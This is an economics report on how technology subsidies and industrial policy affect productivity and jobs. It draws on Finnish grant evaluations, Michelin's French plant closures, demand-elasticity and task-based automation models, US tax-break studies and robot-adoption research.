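# Conditional industrial policy, technology adoption and jobs: when productivity gains become growth without avoidable job loss

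## From a working technology to growth and jobs

Industrial policy is government action meant to change what an economy produces, or how, in pursuit of a public goal. Much of it helps firms buy technology, for example through a grant towards a machine or a tax credit for modernising a plant. Governments hope this spending will produce growth, and usually that growth will bring jobs. The purchase guarantees neither, because a machine can stand idle, and one that runs well may let the firm make the same amount with fewer people. Some governments therefore add conditionality, which obliges a firm that accepts public support to do something beyond the activity the support pays for, such as keeping a site open or training its staff.

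A Finnish manufacturer of industrial pistons bought a computer-controlled machine tool, a robotic arm, a measuring device and design software. The arm took over some tasks, but the company mainly wanted to make larger, lighter and more efficient pistons, which its old equipment could not produce. Production workers learned to run the new machines, and both revenue and employment grew. *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) describes the firm as part of an evaluation of a programme that the EU and the Finnish government fund together. The programme reimburses small and medium-sized manufacturers for 15 to 35 percent of the cost of new technology, typically with a grant of about €80,000. Winning a grant raised employment by 23 percent, based on a comparison of firms that won with firms that applied and lost. The paper checks this result by matching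 firms whose applications had drawn similar written assessments from the programme's officers.

The outcome was different at Michelin's truck-tyre plant in La Roche-sur-Yon, western France. When the company announced that it would stop making truck tyres at Joué-lès-Tours, a minister told the Assemblée nationale that it meant to double capacity at La Roche-sur-Yon, but Michelin closed that plant too, in 2020. *Transparence et évaluation des aides publiques aux entreprises* (2025), the report of a French Sénat inquiry into business aid, reports that Michelin had bought six machines with the help of a tax credit for competitiveness and employment, never used them at the site, and moved them to other plants in Europe. In its defence, Michelin said that the credit came without "any conditions or guidelines for its possible uses" and that it had approached the state about repaying the money voluntarily,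 according to the European Rubber Journal's *Michelin rejects claims of offshoring, misuse of public aid in France* (2025).

### Where the chain breaks

For a technology to add jobs, it must first be feasible, meaning that it can do the task. Firms then have to adopt it, adoption has to raise productivity, higher productivity has to lead to more output, and output has to grow enough to require more workers.

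Firms may fail to adopt even an excellent technology if they have no profitable use for it. Brookings (2026), in a briefing on the spread of artificial intelligence, notes that British firms lack expertise and have trouble identifying uses for AI, and that many small American firms call it "not applicable" to their business. The problem is larger in developing economies, which invest little in innovation even though the returns to catching up appear very high. Economists call this the innovation paradox. Firms can also buy a technology without adopting it, as with the six machines in France.

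AI also shows that firms can adopt a technology without becoming much more productive. In a February 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, cited by Brookings, around 70 percent of firms used AI, yet about 90 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used it for about an hour and a half a week. Results from individual workplaces vary widely. One AI tool raised the output of customer-support staff by 15 percent on average, while experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19 percent longer when they could use the tools of early 2025. Those tools are now old, and the surveyed executives expected effects over the next three years. But better models alone would not provide the complementary investment that many firms lack, meaning spending on other things,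 such as training, management, power or data, that raises the return to a technology.

A more productive factory still has to sell what it makes. Tire Technology International reported in *Michelin announces closure of truck tire plant in France* that Michelin put €70 million into a project to strengthen its La Roche-sur-Yon plant, and blamed the project's failure on intense competition, the advance of cheaper brands and a European premium truck tyre market with no prospect of growth. Weak competition can also stop productivity gains from raising output, since a firm with few rivals may keep its savings as profit instead of cutting prices and selling more. Even when output grows, employment grows only if output grows faster than productivity, which depends heavily on how strongly demand responds to a lower price or a better product.

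In the Finnish firms, however, revenue and employment rose with no detectable change in productivity. Most had not set out to save labour. In their applications, 74 percent gave expansion as a reason for the investment, and only 14 percent mentioned anything to do with the workforce. They brought out new products and exported more. A technology subsidy can therefore raise employment while doing little for productivity, which is a drawback for a government that wants both. Hirvonen and colleagues warn that the firms they studied make specialised goods in small batches, and that mass producers may use the same money to automate.

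### Productivity and the arithmetic of employment

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) measures it as an index of real output divided by an index of the hours worked by everyone, including the self-employed and unpaid family workers. Technology affects this ratio, but so do capital investment, the use of existing capacity, the organisation of production, managers' skill and workers' effort.

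Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs together, not labour alone. In the usual textbook form, output is

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where K is capital, L is labour, a is a number between zero and one that measures how much output depends on capital, and A is total factor productivity. It follows that

growth of labour productivity ≈ growth of A + a × growth of capital per worker.

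If a is one third and a grant lets a firm give each worker 9 percent more machinery, labour productivity rises by about 3 percent even if the firm uses its machines no better than before. A rise in output per worker is therefore weak evidence that public money has brought better methods, since it may only have brought more equipment.

The link from productivity to employment is arithmetic. Employment equals output divided by output per worker, so for small changes

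employment growth ≈ output growth − labour productivity growth.

Likewise, growth in hours worked equals output growth minus growth in productivity per hour. In the American nonfarm business sector, output grew by 2.5 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2026 and productivity by 2.1 percent, so hours grew by 0.4 percent. In manufacturing, hours fell by 0.3 percent a year even though productivity grew by only 0.5 percent, because output grew by just 0.2 percent. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics measures output differently in the two sectors, so small differences between them are unreliable, but the subtraction holds within each.

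This is arithmetic, and it does not show that American hours would have grown by 2.5 percent a year if productivity had stood still. Without the productivity gains, firms would have had higher costs and would probably have sold less. The 2.1 percent productivity growth also does not isolate the effect of AI. It is higher than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle and equal to the average since 1947.

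### When is a job loss avoidable?

Displacement is the loss of work that occurs when a technology takes over tasks people did. Some displacement results from the technology itself, and some from how a firm chose to introduce it. In this report, a job loss is avoidable if another feasible way of adopting the same technology would have prevented it without lowering output. This is a working definition, not a legal or statistical one, and hard cases show where it needs to be more precise.

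When a firm pays a worker to leave and then closes the post, it dismisses nobody, but the town has one post fewer, and a school-leaver who might have filled it must look elsewhere. Whether that loss was avoidable depends on whether keeping the post was feasible. "Feasible" has to mean that the firm would still gain from the technology after paying for the gentler way of adopting it. Otherwise almost every job loss would count as avoidable, because a firm that cannot sell more and needs fewer hours of work could still pay someone to do very little without reducing its output. Under this definition, many posts that close through voluntary departures are unavoidable losses.

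French politicians disagree about how voluntary such departures are. In 2026 Michelin announced that it would cut 1,500 posts in France over three years. The industry minister described the cuts as voluntary departures on terms that the company was negotiating with the unions. The opposition deputy Marianne Maximi rejected that description in her question to the government, *Suppressions d'emploi chez Michelin*, arguing that repeated rounds of cuts create a climate of fear among employees. The Sénat inquiry also called such plans voluntary in name only. There is less doubt about retirements. The luxury group LVMH planned to remove 1,200 posts from its wine and spirits business partly by not replacing people who retired, which forces no one out. The plan's effect would look very different if measured by dismissals rather than by posts lost, and a condition on a subsidy could sensibly target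 either.

The clearest example of an avoidable job loss is a dismissal where retraining would have been cheap. Suppose a firm dismisses a machinist and recruits someone who can program the new machine, when a €3,000 course would have taught the machinist to do it. The firm's output is the same either way. Workers at the Finnish piston maker learned new skills of this kind. But if the firm in our example had retrained the machinist, it would not have hired the recruit, so retraining would have prevented a dismissal without changing the number of jobs.

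A firm that would have closed without the technology is a harder case. Suppose it employs 100 people, automates and survives with 70. The technology eliminated 30 jobs compared with the previous year's payroll, but saved 70 compared with closure. Neither comparison shows whether the losses were avoidable, because that depends on whether the firm could have automated in a way that kept more workers. If it could have kept at most 80 people at the same output and still gained from the investment, ten of the losses were avoidable and twenty were not. This is difficult for a ministry to establish, because the firm knows its order book far better and has a strong incentive to claim that closure was the only alternative.

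La Roche-sur-Yon fits none of these cases well. The machines never ran there, so they cannot have displaced any of its 619 employees. The job losses would count as avoidable only if using the machines there would have kept the site viable, which it would not have done if Michelin is right about the market.

Job losses at the adopting firm can also differ from job losses across the economy. A firm that grows with a subsidised machine may take orders from a rival, whose workers then lose their jobs even though the rival has adopted no new technology. The 23 percent figure from Finland comes from comparing firms, so it does not measure how many jobs the country gained. However, Hirvonen and colleagues found only limited evidence that spillovers between firms drove the result, and the programme's officers sometimes turned down applications that might distort local competition. The losses from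 a plant closure also depend on whether they are counted for the town or the country. When Michelin shut its plants at Cholet and Vannes, a decision that affected 1,254 employees, it moved the remaining production to existing factories in France, Italy and Poland, so only some of that work left the country.

### Why industrial policy returned

Governments never stopped practising industrial policy, but for decades most economists advised against it. In 1993 the World Bank concluded that selective interventions in East Asia "generally did not work". Critics usually objected on practical grounds, arguing that officials know too little to choose well and that firms lobby for money they should not get. Opinion shifted as governments took up problems that markets were not solving. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) name the green transition, fragile supply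 chains, the shortage of good jobs and rivalry with China. They also find that recent, more careful studies are more favourable to industrial policy than older ones. The World Bank has since reversed its position. Vishnu Venugopalan, reviewing the Bank's 2026 report for a Harvard project, writes that all 183 countries it surveyed target at least one industry, and that business subsidies in upper-middle-income economies average 4.2 percent of GDP, the highest on record.

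Spending on that scale revived an old question about what firms owe in return. The question became urgent in France because formal redundancy plans doubled between 2022 and 2024, some of them at companies that were receiving aid and paying dividends. Estimates of the aid vary widely. The Sénat put aid to business in 2023 at €211 billion or more, or €108 billion on a narrower count. The government's planning body, HCSP (2025), preferred €112 billion, or about €180 billion with general relief on payroll contributions. Employers answer that they also pay unusually heavy taxes, so part of the aid only returns what the state has taken. The government made the same point in 2026, replying to a question about Michelin from the deputy Julien Brugerolles. It added that France would have to debate the level of aid to business, and perhaps also the conditions attached to it.

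## How a productivity gain changes the number of jobs

An industry that becomes more productive may add jobs or cut them, and American textile mills have done both. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, yet the mills hired more workers because consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Employment in mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth later fell from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Trade explains some of that fall, but *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

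### One industry

Bessen explains both the rise and the fall with the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose labour is an industry's only cost and each worker makes A units. Making q units then takes L = q/A workers, and each unit costs w/A, where w is the wage. If A rises while the wage stays the same, the unit cost falls in proportion.

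Bessen assumes that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to buyers. To allow for firms that keep part of it, let φ (phi) be the share that reaches the price, in proportional terms, so that the price varies with A^(−φ). If the elasticity of demand is ε (epsilon), sales vary with the price to the power −ε, and therefore with A^(φε). Dividing sales by output per worker gives employment:

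L is proportional to A^(φε − 1)

The number of jobs grows only if φε is greater than 1. The table applies this condition to a 20 percent rise in output per worker, which is within the 15 to 30 percent range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for most workplace experiments with AI.

| Share of saving passed on (φ) | Elasticity of demand (ε) | Price | Sales | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
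| 1 | 0.5 | −16.7% | +9.5% | −8.7% |
| 1 | 1 | −16.7% | +20.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −16.7% | +31.5% | +9.5% |
| 1 | 2 | −16.7% | +44.0% | +20.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −8.7% | +14.7% | −4.5% |

At a demand elasticity of 1.5, the industry adds jobs if firms pass on more than two thirds of the cost saving to customers and loses jobs if they pass on less. Competition can therefore determine whether a subsidised technology adds jobs, even when the technology and the customers are the same. In *Services Now Outpace Manufacturing as the Engine of Development* (2026), the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik warns that retail chains and digital platforms will capture the gains in services unless competition policy, regulation and a stronger voice for workers restrain them.

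Access to larger markets raises the elasticity of demand. A country's shoe factories may soon run out of customers at home, but if they can export, a lower price also wins customers from foreign rivals. A World Economic Forum column (2015) on Rodrik's research notes that developing countries are usually too small to influence world prices for manufactures. The formula doesn't apply to an exporter in that position. It has no reason to cut its price, but it expands because the productivity gain makes each unit more profitable.

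Elasticity also changes as a market matures. Bessen's very rough estimates fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. When cloth is expensive, people buy only what they need most, such as a first set of clothes. As it gets cheaper, they buy more clothes, then curtains, and eventually they have all the cloth they want. Faster technical progress therefore speeds up job growth while a market is young and job losses once it is saturated.

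### What the formula assumes

Wages are rarely a firm's only cost. If they make up half the cost of a unit, a 1 percent rise in output per worker cuts that cost by only about half a percent, so the price elasticity of demand has to exceed 2 before jobs grow, even if the firm passes the whole saving on to buyers. If wages make up 30 percent, it has to exceed 3.3. The required elasticity is lower when the firm's suppliers become more productive too.

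Pass-through depends not only on the number of competitors but also on how demand responds to price and whether rivals have the same technology. A monopolist facing a constant elasticity of demand would keep the same percentage mark-up and pass on the saving in full. If slower rivals set the market price, the only firm with a new machine can keep the whole saving until they catch up.

The formula also assumes the product stays the same. A new product, like those the Finnish manufacturers brought out, can raise demand at any given price. Demand can also fall without a change in price. Employment fell below Bessen's predictions in American steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, as globalisation hurt both industries.

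Most importantly for AI, the formula assumes that extra output needs extra people. That was a safe assumption for most of the last century. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Bessen expected automation to remain mostly partial for another ten or twenty years, but based this forecast on the failings of 2010s AI, so it is a weaker guide now.

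*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire AI workers alongside people. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, where the formula predicts more jobs, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. Reduced hiring causes more of the loss than dismissals do, so a rule against dismissals would miss much of it. At elasticities of 4 and 8, unemployment rises by less than one point. AI does about a third of the work in either case, but firms use it to fill new posts when they can grow and to replace people when they cannot. The exact figures depend on the simulation's setup, but they suggest that demand may have to be much more elastic than the formula implies if AI can fill whole posts.

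### Tasks, machines and new work

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a model that describes automation more directly. They treat production as a set of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves cutting, sewing, inspecting and packing. If a machine can do a task, the firm uses either the machine or a worker, whichever is cheaper. New technology affects the demand for labour in several ways.

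When a machine can do a task more cheaply than people, the firm switches to the machine and a smaller share of its spending goes to wages, which is called displacement. But the switch also lowers the firm's costs. If the firm cuts prices and sells more, it needs more people for the tasks machines still cannot do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect, and its size depends on how much money the machine saves. Technology can also create new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, such as programming a machine tool or designing a piston that the old equipment could not make. These new tasks raise the share of spending that goes to wages again.

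The model does not guarantee that new tasks will appear fast enough to offset displacement. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing*, contrast it with a model by Daniel Susskind in which automation gradually spreads to every kind of task, no new tasks arise for people, and workers inevitably become poorer. The disagreement matters more as AI improves, because people have to be better or cheaper than AI at the new tasks too.

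### So-so automation

Suppose making a product takes 100 tasks, each of which always accounts for 1 percent of the firm's costs, and people do 60 of them. The firm automates six of those 60, so labour's share of its costs falls by a tenth, from 60 to 54 percent. Assume that wages stay the same, the firm passes all its savings on to customers, and the elasticity of demand is 2.

If machines do the six tasks for 90 percent less than workers, the cost of the product falls by 13 percent, and sales grow enough for the firm to end up with about 3 percent more jobs. If the machines are only 5 percent cheaper than workers, the product's cost falls by just 0.3 percent and the firm ends up with almost 10 percent fewer jobs. The firm automates the same number of tasks in both cases, but the smaller saving brings in few new customers.

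Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for technology that is just good enough for firms to adopt, so it displaces workers, but saves too little to create much work elsewhere. Their examples are self-checkout tills and automated telephone menus. On this view, technology that raises productivity only slightly is a greater threat to workers than technology that raises it a lot, provided that the more productive technology still leaves work for people to do.

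Labour productivity is a poor way to detect the problem. In the example with the 5 percent saving, output per worker rises by about 11 percent because the firm makes slightly more with 10 percent fewer workers, but total factor productivity rises by only about 0.3 percent. A ministry that judged its grants by output per worker would count this as a success.

Subsidies can also make so-so automation more common. Suppose a machine costs €120,000 over its life and replaces work for which a firm would have paid €100,000, so the firm would not normally buy it. With a grant for 25 percent of the cost, the firm pays €90,000, so it buys the machine and cuts the jobs, even though the machine's full cost is higher than that of the labour it replaces. The risk is greatest when a programme subsidises equipment regardless of how the firm intends to use it. Some economists would go further and steer technology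 towards uses that complement people.

### The rest of the economy

Jobs that one industry loses may reappear in others. In the table's first row, buyers who used to spend €100 on the product now spend about €91, because the price has fallen by more than sales have risen. That leaves them about €9 for other things. Wages are the only cost in that example, so the industry's wage bill has also fallen by about €9. If buyers spend the money on goods and services whose producers pay similar wages, those producers need about as many extra workers as the industry has lost. If firms keep part of the saving instead, the effect on jobs depends on whether and where their owners spend the profits.

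Autor and Salomons estimated how productivity growth changed employment in 19 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. To separate technology from local booms and slumps, they measured an industry's progress by the growth of total factor productivity in the same industry in other countries. Productivity growth cut employment in the industries where it occurred by about 8 percent over the period. But it raised employment by about 13 percent in industries that bought their products, which benefited from cheaper or better inputs, and by about 11 percent through the growth of national income. Including a small effect on suppliers, the net gain was nearly 20 percent.

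The income effect is the least certain part of that estimate. Autor and Salomons inferred it from the fact that industries tend to employ more people when the rest of the economy grows, but a rising population or an ordinary boom would produce the same pattern. They could not separate automation from other sources of productivity growth, and their data end well before modern AI. They also found that labour's share of income fell in the industries that became more productive, and that gains elsewhere did not make up for it.

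*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how reallocation could fail. In its model, each firm gains by replacing workers but ignores the loss of those workers' spending, much of which would have gone to other firms. Better AI makes this worse, because each firm also expects to take market share from rivals, and those gains cancel out when every firm automates. The paper does not conclude that better AI makes society poorer overall, since lower prices let each dollar buy more. Its mechanism depends on owners spending less of the saved wages in the same markets than the workers would have.

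Even if spending holds up, the new jobs may be in another town or require other skills. A dismissed machinist, for example, would need years of training to become a nurse. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, argues that automation may not cause mass unemployment but may still force workers into disruptive moves between industries and occupations.

Workers may also move to less productive jobs. The economist William Baumol showed in the 1960s that labour tends to shift from industries where technology advances quickly to those where it advances slowly, if buyers cannot easily substitute one kind of product for the other. A factory worker may move to a hospital job in a rich country, or to selling fruit by the road in a poor one.

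A hypothetical country has 24 factory workers who each produce €5,000 a year and 76 street traders who each produce €1,000. Factory productivity rises by 20 percent, but factories cannot sell more goods, so they need only 20 workers. If the other four become traders and produce as much as the existing ones, national output rises by 2 percent. That gain could be smaller if the new traders mostly take customers from existing ones. If the four instead find work as productive as their old jobs, output rises by 10 percent. The unemployment rate is zero in both cases, so it does not show the difference.

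*Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) models this risk for developing economies, where many people work informally, outside registered firms. Under some assumptions about how readily AI replaces labour, cheaper AI shrinks formal employment and pushes people into informal work. Under other assumptions, formal firms grow, people spend more on informal goods and services, and wages rise across the economy.

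### Can factories still employ large numbers of people?

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grew rich by moving people out of low-productivity work, many of them into factories. Factories could employ large numbers of low-skilled people without needing much from a country's government or infrastructure. But Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, found that developing countries were running out of opportunities to industrialise, and that this was happening sooner and at much lower incomes than it had for earlier industrialisers. Asian countries and exporters of manufactures had largely escaped the trend.

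At that time Rodrik thought trade was the main cause in poor countries. Faster productivity growth could explain why manufacturing's share of jobs had fallen, but it should have raised manufacturing's share of real output, which had fallen as well. Rodrik's more recent *On productivism* (2026) gives technology a much larger role. To compete, factories in poor countries now need methods that use a lot of capital and skill, which are scarce there, and few low-skilled workers, who are plentiful. Rodrik's *New Technologies, Global Value Chains, and the Developing Economies* adds that when companies spread production across several countries, local producers have little room to use cheap labour in place of other inputs, so low wages are less of an advantage.

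Rodrik explains this change of mind most fully in *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic*, published by Social Europe. Mexico's manufactured exports have grown more than tenfold since it joined a free-trade area with the United States and Canada in 1994, but the country's productivity has declined. In Ethiopia, Bangladesh, India and even Vietnam, manufacturing employment and productivity now move in opposite directions, whereas they rose together in the early East Asian industrialisers. Mexico's experience is an important qualification to the case for larger markets, because it shows that exports can grow enormously while most of the workforce remains in unproductive jobs outside the exporting firms.

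The decline in factory work is less clear in newer data. In *A manufacturing renaissance*, Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021) assembled figures for 51 countries and found that manufacturing's share of employment rose between 2010 and 2018, from 11.9 to 13.4 percent in developing Asia and by 1.2 points to 8.4 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. The African rise disappears when they use Rodrik's original set of countries. Small unregistered firms that sell to local customers appear to account for much of the African growth. Rodrik regards such growth as a sign of the problem because these firms tend to be unproductive. Kruse and colleagues are more hopeful because some of the firms use modern methods. Whether these firms become more productive matters more for living standards than the rise in manufacturing's share of employment.

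The economics blogger Noah Smith raises other objections in his Noahpinion post *Do poor countries need a new development strategy*. Rodrik's 2015 estimates imply that manufacturing employment now peaks at 18.9 percent of the workforce instead of 21.5 percent, a modest fall. Bangladesh has tripled its income per person since 1995 while moving people into factories. Even a highly automated factory can raise living standards, because its workers and owners spend their income locally, which creates jobs in shops and restaurants.

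Smith is right that growth and factory employment are separate goals, but the last argument depends on the income staying in the country. Rodrik replies that export factories now import most of their materials and machinery, so only a small share of the value they produce reaches the local economy. Bangladesh's experience shows that industrialisation remained possible in recent decades, but not whether a country starting now could do the same with newer technology.

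Rodrik instead proposes raising productivity in services that employ many people, such as shops, restaurants and care. In the United States, output per worker hour in retail grew by 2.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2024, compared with 0.2 percent in manufacturing. The Colombian discount chains D1 and Ara buy almost everything from local suppliers. Research that Rodrik cites found that such supply chains raised formal employment in manufacturing and agriculture by several percentage points without reducing employment overall.

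However, most of these services cannot turn to exports when the home market is saturated. A restaurant that can serve twice as many meals per cook will keep all its cooks only if local people eat out about twice as often. Rodrik expects a growing middle class to provide much of that demand, but also thinks governments will have to help small businesses become productive enough to meet it.

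## What happened to jobs when firms adopted new technology

Firms that buy new machines usually grow faster than firms that do not, but the machines may not be the reason. A firm with many orders buys equipment and hires people at the same time, and it would have hired some of them without the new equipment. Economists therefore look for cases where something other than a firm's own prospects made technology cheaper for it than for other firms. Subsidies create such cases, and they are also the closest test of what a government can expect when it pays firms to modernise.

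### Grants for machinery in Finland

The Finnish technology grants suit this kind of comparison because every applicant wanted to invest. Officers turned down about 15 percent of applications, sometimes because the region's budget had run out or because the firm proposed to buy a second-hand machine. Neither reason has much to do with whether the firm was about to grow. Hirvonen and colleagues followed firms that won grants and firms that were turned down, from five years before the application to five years after it. Before they applied, the two groups invested and hired at similar rates. Afterwards, the firms with grants bought about €100,000 more machinery than the rejected firms. The rejected firms did not catch up later, so the grants did more than bring purchases forward.

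Employment responded more slowly than investment, with most of the rise coming within four years. The gain was similar when grant recipients were compared with firms other than rejected applicants. *What Do Technology Grants Do?* (2025), a presentation of the same study, covers 2,031 firms with 18 employees on average and reports a 22 percent gain relative to similar firms that never applied. Results were also similar in a comparison based on a change in the programme's definition of a small firm, which unexpectedly improved some firms' chances because small firms have priority for grants.

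The winners hired the same kinds of people they already employed. The average worker's education changed by 0.004 years, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise of more than 0.15 years. The share of production workers stayed the same. Wages did not change, perhaps because industry-wide agreements set most of them. Labour's share of revenue, which should fall when machines take over tasks, also stayed the same.

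Revenue rose by about 30 percent, but productivity did not rise detectably, even though half of the applicants had named it as a goal. Hirvonen and colleagues plausibly suggest that a firm that could gain a lot from automation would probably have paid for it without help, so an €80,000 grant mostly changes the decisions of firms considering a modest upgrade. The grants also made firms slightly more likely to survive. Some applicants described the investment as a way to keep up with a changing market, and those firms would have declined if they had not invested.

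The programme aimed to create jobs, among other goals, but did not require grant winners to hire anyone. Each additional job at a winning firm cost about €40,000 in grants, without subtracting any jobs that competitors may have lost.

### A tax break for American factories

When an American company buys equipment, it normally deducts the cost from its taxable profits over several years. Bonus depreciation, which began in 2001, lets it deduct more of the cost at once. The total deduction stays the same, but the company gets the tax savings sooner.

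Suppose a machine costs $100,000, the tax rate is 35 percent and the interest rate is 7 percent. If the company deducts the cost in five equal yearly parts, starting now, the tax saving is worth about $30,700 today. An immediate deduction is worth $35,000, so the company gains about $4,300. If the ordinary rules spread the deduction over ten years, the saving is worth about $26,300 and the gain from an immediate deduction doubles to about $8,700. Factories that use equipment with slow write-offs therefore benefit most from the policy.

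Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, used confidential census records from 1997 to 2011 to compare the third of manufacturing plants that benefited most from the policy with the other two thirds. The two groups had followed similar paths before the policy began. By 2011, the plants that benefited most had 7.8 percent more capital and 9.5 percent more employees, relative to the others. The number of production workers rose by 11.5 percent and the number of other staff by 8.1 percent.

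These gains are relative. American manufacturing was losing jobs during this period, so some of the gains may be existing jobs that the favoured plants kept while other plants made cuts. Curtis and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the tax break propped up factories with no future. The gains were large in younger plants, in high-skill industries and in industries where firms were more likely to adopt robots.

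A cheaper machine can replace workers, but it also lowers the plant's costs, so the plant may sell more and need more of every input, including workers. Curtis and colleagues estimate that this growth, called the scale effect, raised the use of all inputs by about 10 percent. The number of production workers rose by more than that, which implies that the new equipment needed people to run it. The number of other staff rose by less, so the equipment may have replaced a little of their work. This is the opposite of the common fear that machines replace factory workers and favour office staff.

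Average earnings at the favoured plants fell by 2.7 percent, entirely because the makeup of the workforce changed rather than because of pay cuts. The plants employed a larger share of young people, women, Black and Hispanic workers and people with less education, groups that earned less on average. The policy opened jobs to people who often struggle to get them, but it did not deliver the higher average pay that supporters of investment incentives often promise.

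The supported investment did not raise productivity either. British, Italian and Hungarian studies of investment subsidies, which Hirvonen and colleagues review, also found more jobs without higher productivity. Firms' costs fell because taxpayers covered part of them, not because each worker produced more. The jobs were real, but they are weak evidence that the supported technology raised efficiency.

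Factories might also have drawn their additional workers from other employers nearby. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, tested this by comparing American counties according to how much their industries benefited from the tax break. Total employment rose more in the counties that benefited more, at a cost of $53,000 per job, but average earnings again did not. Capital kept growing after employment levelled off, from which Garrett and colleagues infer that firms find it easier to replace labour with capital over time. This inference is in tension with the finding that equipment and production workers are complements, and it is a reason not to assume that employment gains seen over ten years would continue for twenty.

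### Robots in American towns

Industrial robots are a narrower technology than the machinery in these programmes, and firms often buy them to do work that people were doing. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Acemoglu and Restrepo, estimated the effect of robots on whole local labour markets by comparing areas with different mixes of industries. An area where many people worked in car factories was more exposed to robots than one where most worked in hospitals. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how quickly each of 19 industries adopted robots in other countries between 1990 and 2007, according to *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. They did not use the number of robots in each area because a local boom or labour shortage might lead firms to buy robots and also change employment directly.

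Nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. If the country has about 1,600 adults for every 1,000 workers, each robot eliminated about three jobs. The total by 2020 was about 400,000 jobs, according to MIT's Sloan business school. The area that installs the robot loses more, about six jobs, because people elsewhere also benefit from the cheaper goods and spend some of the savings.

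Other forces, such as competition from Chinese imports, may have hurt the same areas. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the most exposed areas had not been following a different trend before 1990, which makes a long-running local decline an unlikely explanation. They also found that other kinds of capital did not have the same effect as robots. This helps reconcile their results with the tax study, since most of the equipment that American factories bought was not robots.

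### When adopters grow and competitors shrink

Factories that install robots often add staff. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) covers 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but they employed a fifth of all manufacturing workers. Hours worked at these firms grew by 10.9 percent more than at other firms in the same industry, and value added, which is revenue minus the cost of bought-in goods and services, grew by 20 percent more. Productivity rose, unlike in Finland, but the workers' share of value added fell by 4.3 percentage points.

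Employment grew at the firms that bought robots but fell at their competitors. A firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent for every additional 10 percentage points of its market held by competitors that bought robots. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that robots reduced employment in an average industry by 3.2 percent, including the gains at firms that bought them.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 jobs, 200 of them at firms that buy robots. The estimated job gain at these firms is smaller when large firms are given more weight, at about 3.5 percent, or 7 jobs. Competition from the robot adopters eliminates 39 jobs, leaving the industry with 968. The losses exceed the gains because adopters need fewer hours of work for each sale. If a customer moves an order from a firm that needs ten people to fill it to one that needs eight, two jobs disappear even though the second firm is hiring. The industry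 can avoid a net loss only if its total sales grow.

The 3.2 percent figure is less certain than the reasoning behind it. The margin of error around the competitors' losses is wide, so the true loss from competition could be under 1 percent or as high as 7 percent. No grant or tax rule determined which firms bought robots, so the adopters may have been firms that were about to grow and take customers from their rivals anyway. The calculation also leaves out other industries, where cheaper goods may have created jobs, as Autor and Salomons found for productivity growth in general.

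*Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) reports more positive results for French manufacturing. Investment in modern production equipment of all kinds, including automation, raised employment at the plant, firm and industry levels, even for unskilled industrial workers. Sales, exports and profits rose, consumer prices fell, and wages did not change.

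To separate cause from effect, Aghion and colleagues used changes in productivity at the foreign companies that make the equipment. When a supplier becomes more productive, the French manufacturers that already buy from it can invest more cheaply, regardless of their own prospects. This is stronger evidence than comparing firms that chose to buy robots with firms that did not. The study covers a broader range of machines over a longer period, from 1995 to 2017, so it does not directly contradict the result for robots.

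Employment across an industry rose only where French firms faced competition from imports. In those industries, a more efficient French factory could win orders from foreign ones, so many of the workers who lost out were in other countries. In industries sheltered from imports, it could grow mostly by taking orders from French rivals. *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (2023), by the same economists, found that employment and wages rose in French areas with more of this investment but fell in American areas with more robots.

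A national government may be satisfied with jobs won from abroad, but the gain partly depends on other governments not subsidising their own firms in the same way, and European countries share many markets. If France and Italy both subsidise machines for their ceramics factories, neither can count on taking the other's customers.

The same reasoning applies less strongly to the Finnish grants. The winning firms mostly made specialised goods and often sold them abroad, so any losses were probably spread over many countries and would be hard to detect. About half of the people the winners hired had not been working for another firm, and few came from firms whose applications had failed.

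### Robots in East Asia

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries, where wages are high and dismissed workers can usually claim unemployment benefits. The World Bank's *Future Jobs* (2025), by Arias, Fukuzawa and colleagues, examines robots, artificial intelligence and digital platforms in developing East Asia and the Pacific. It concludes that new technologies have increased employment there because firms became more productive and expanded, creating more jobs than the technologies displaced.

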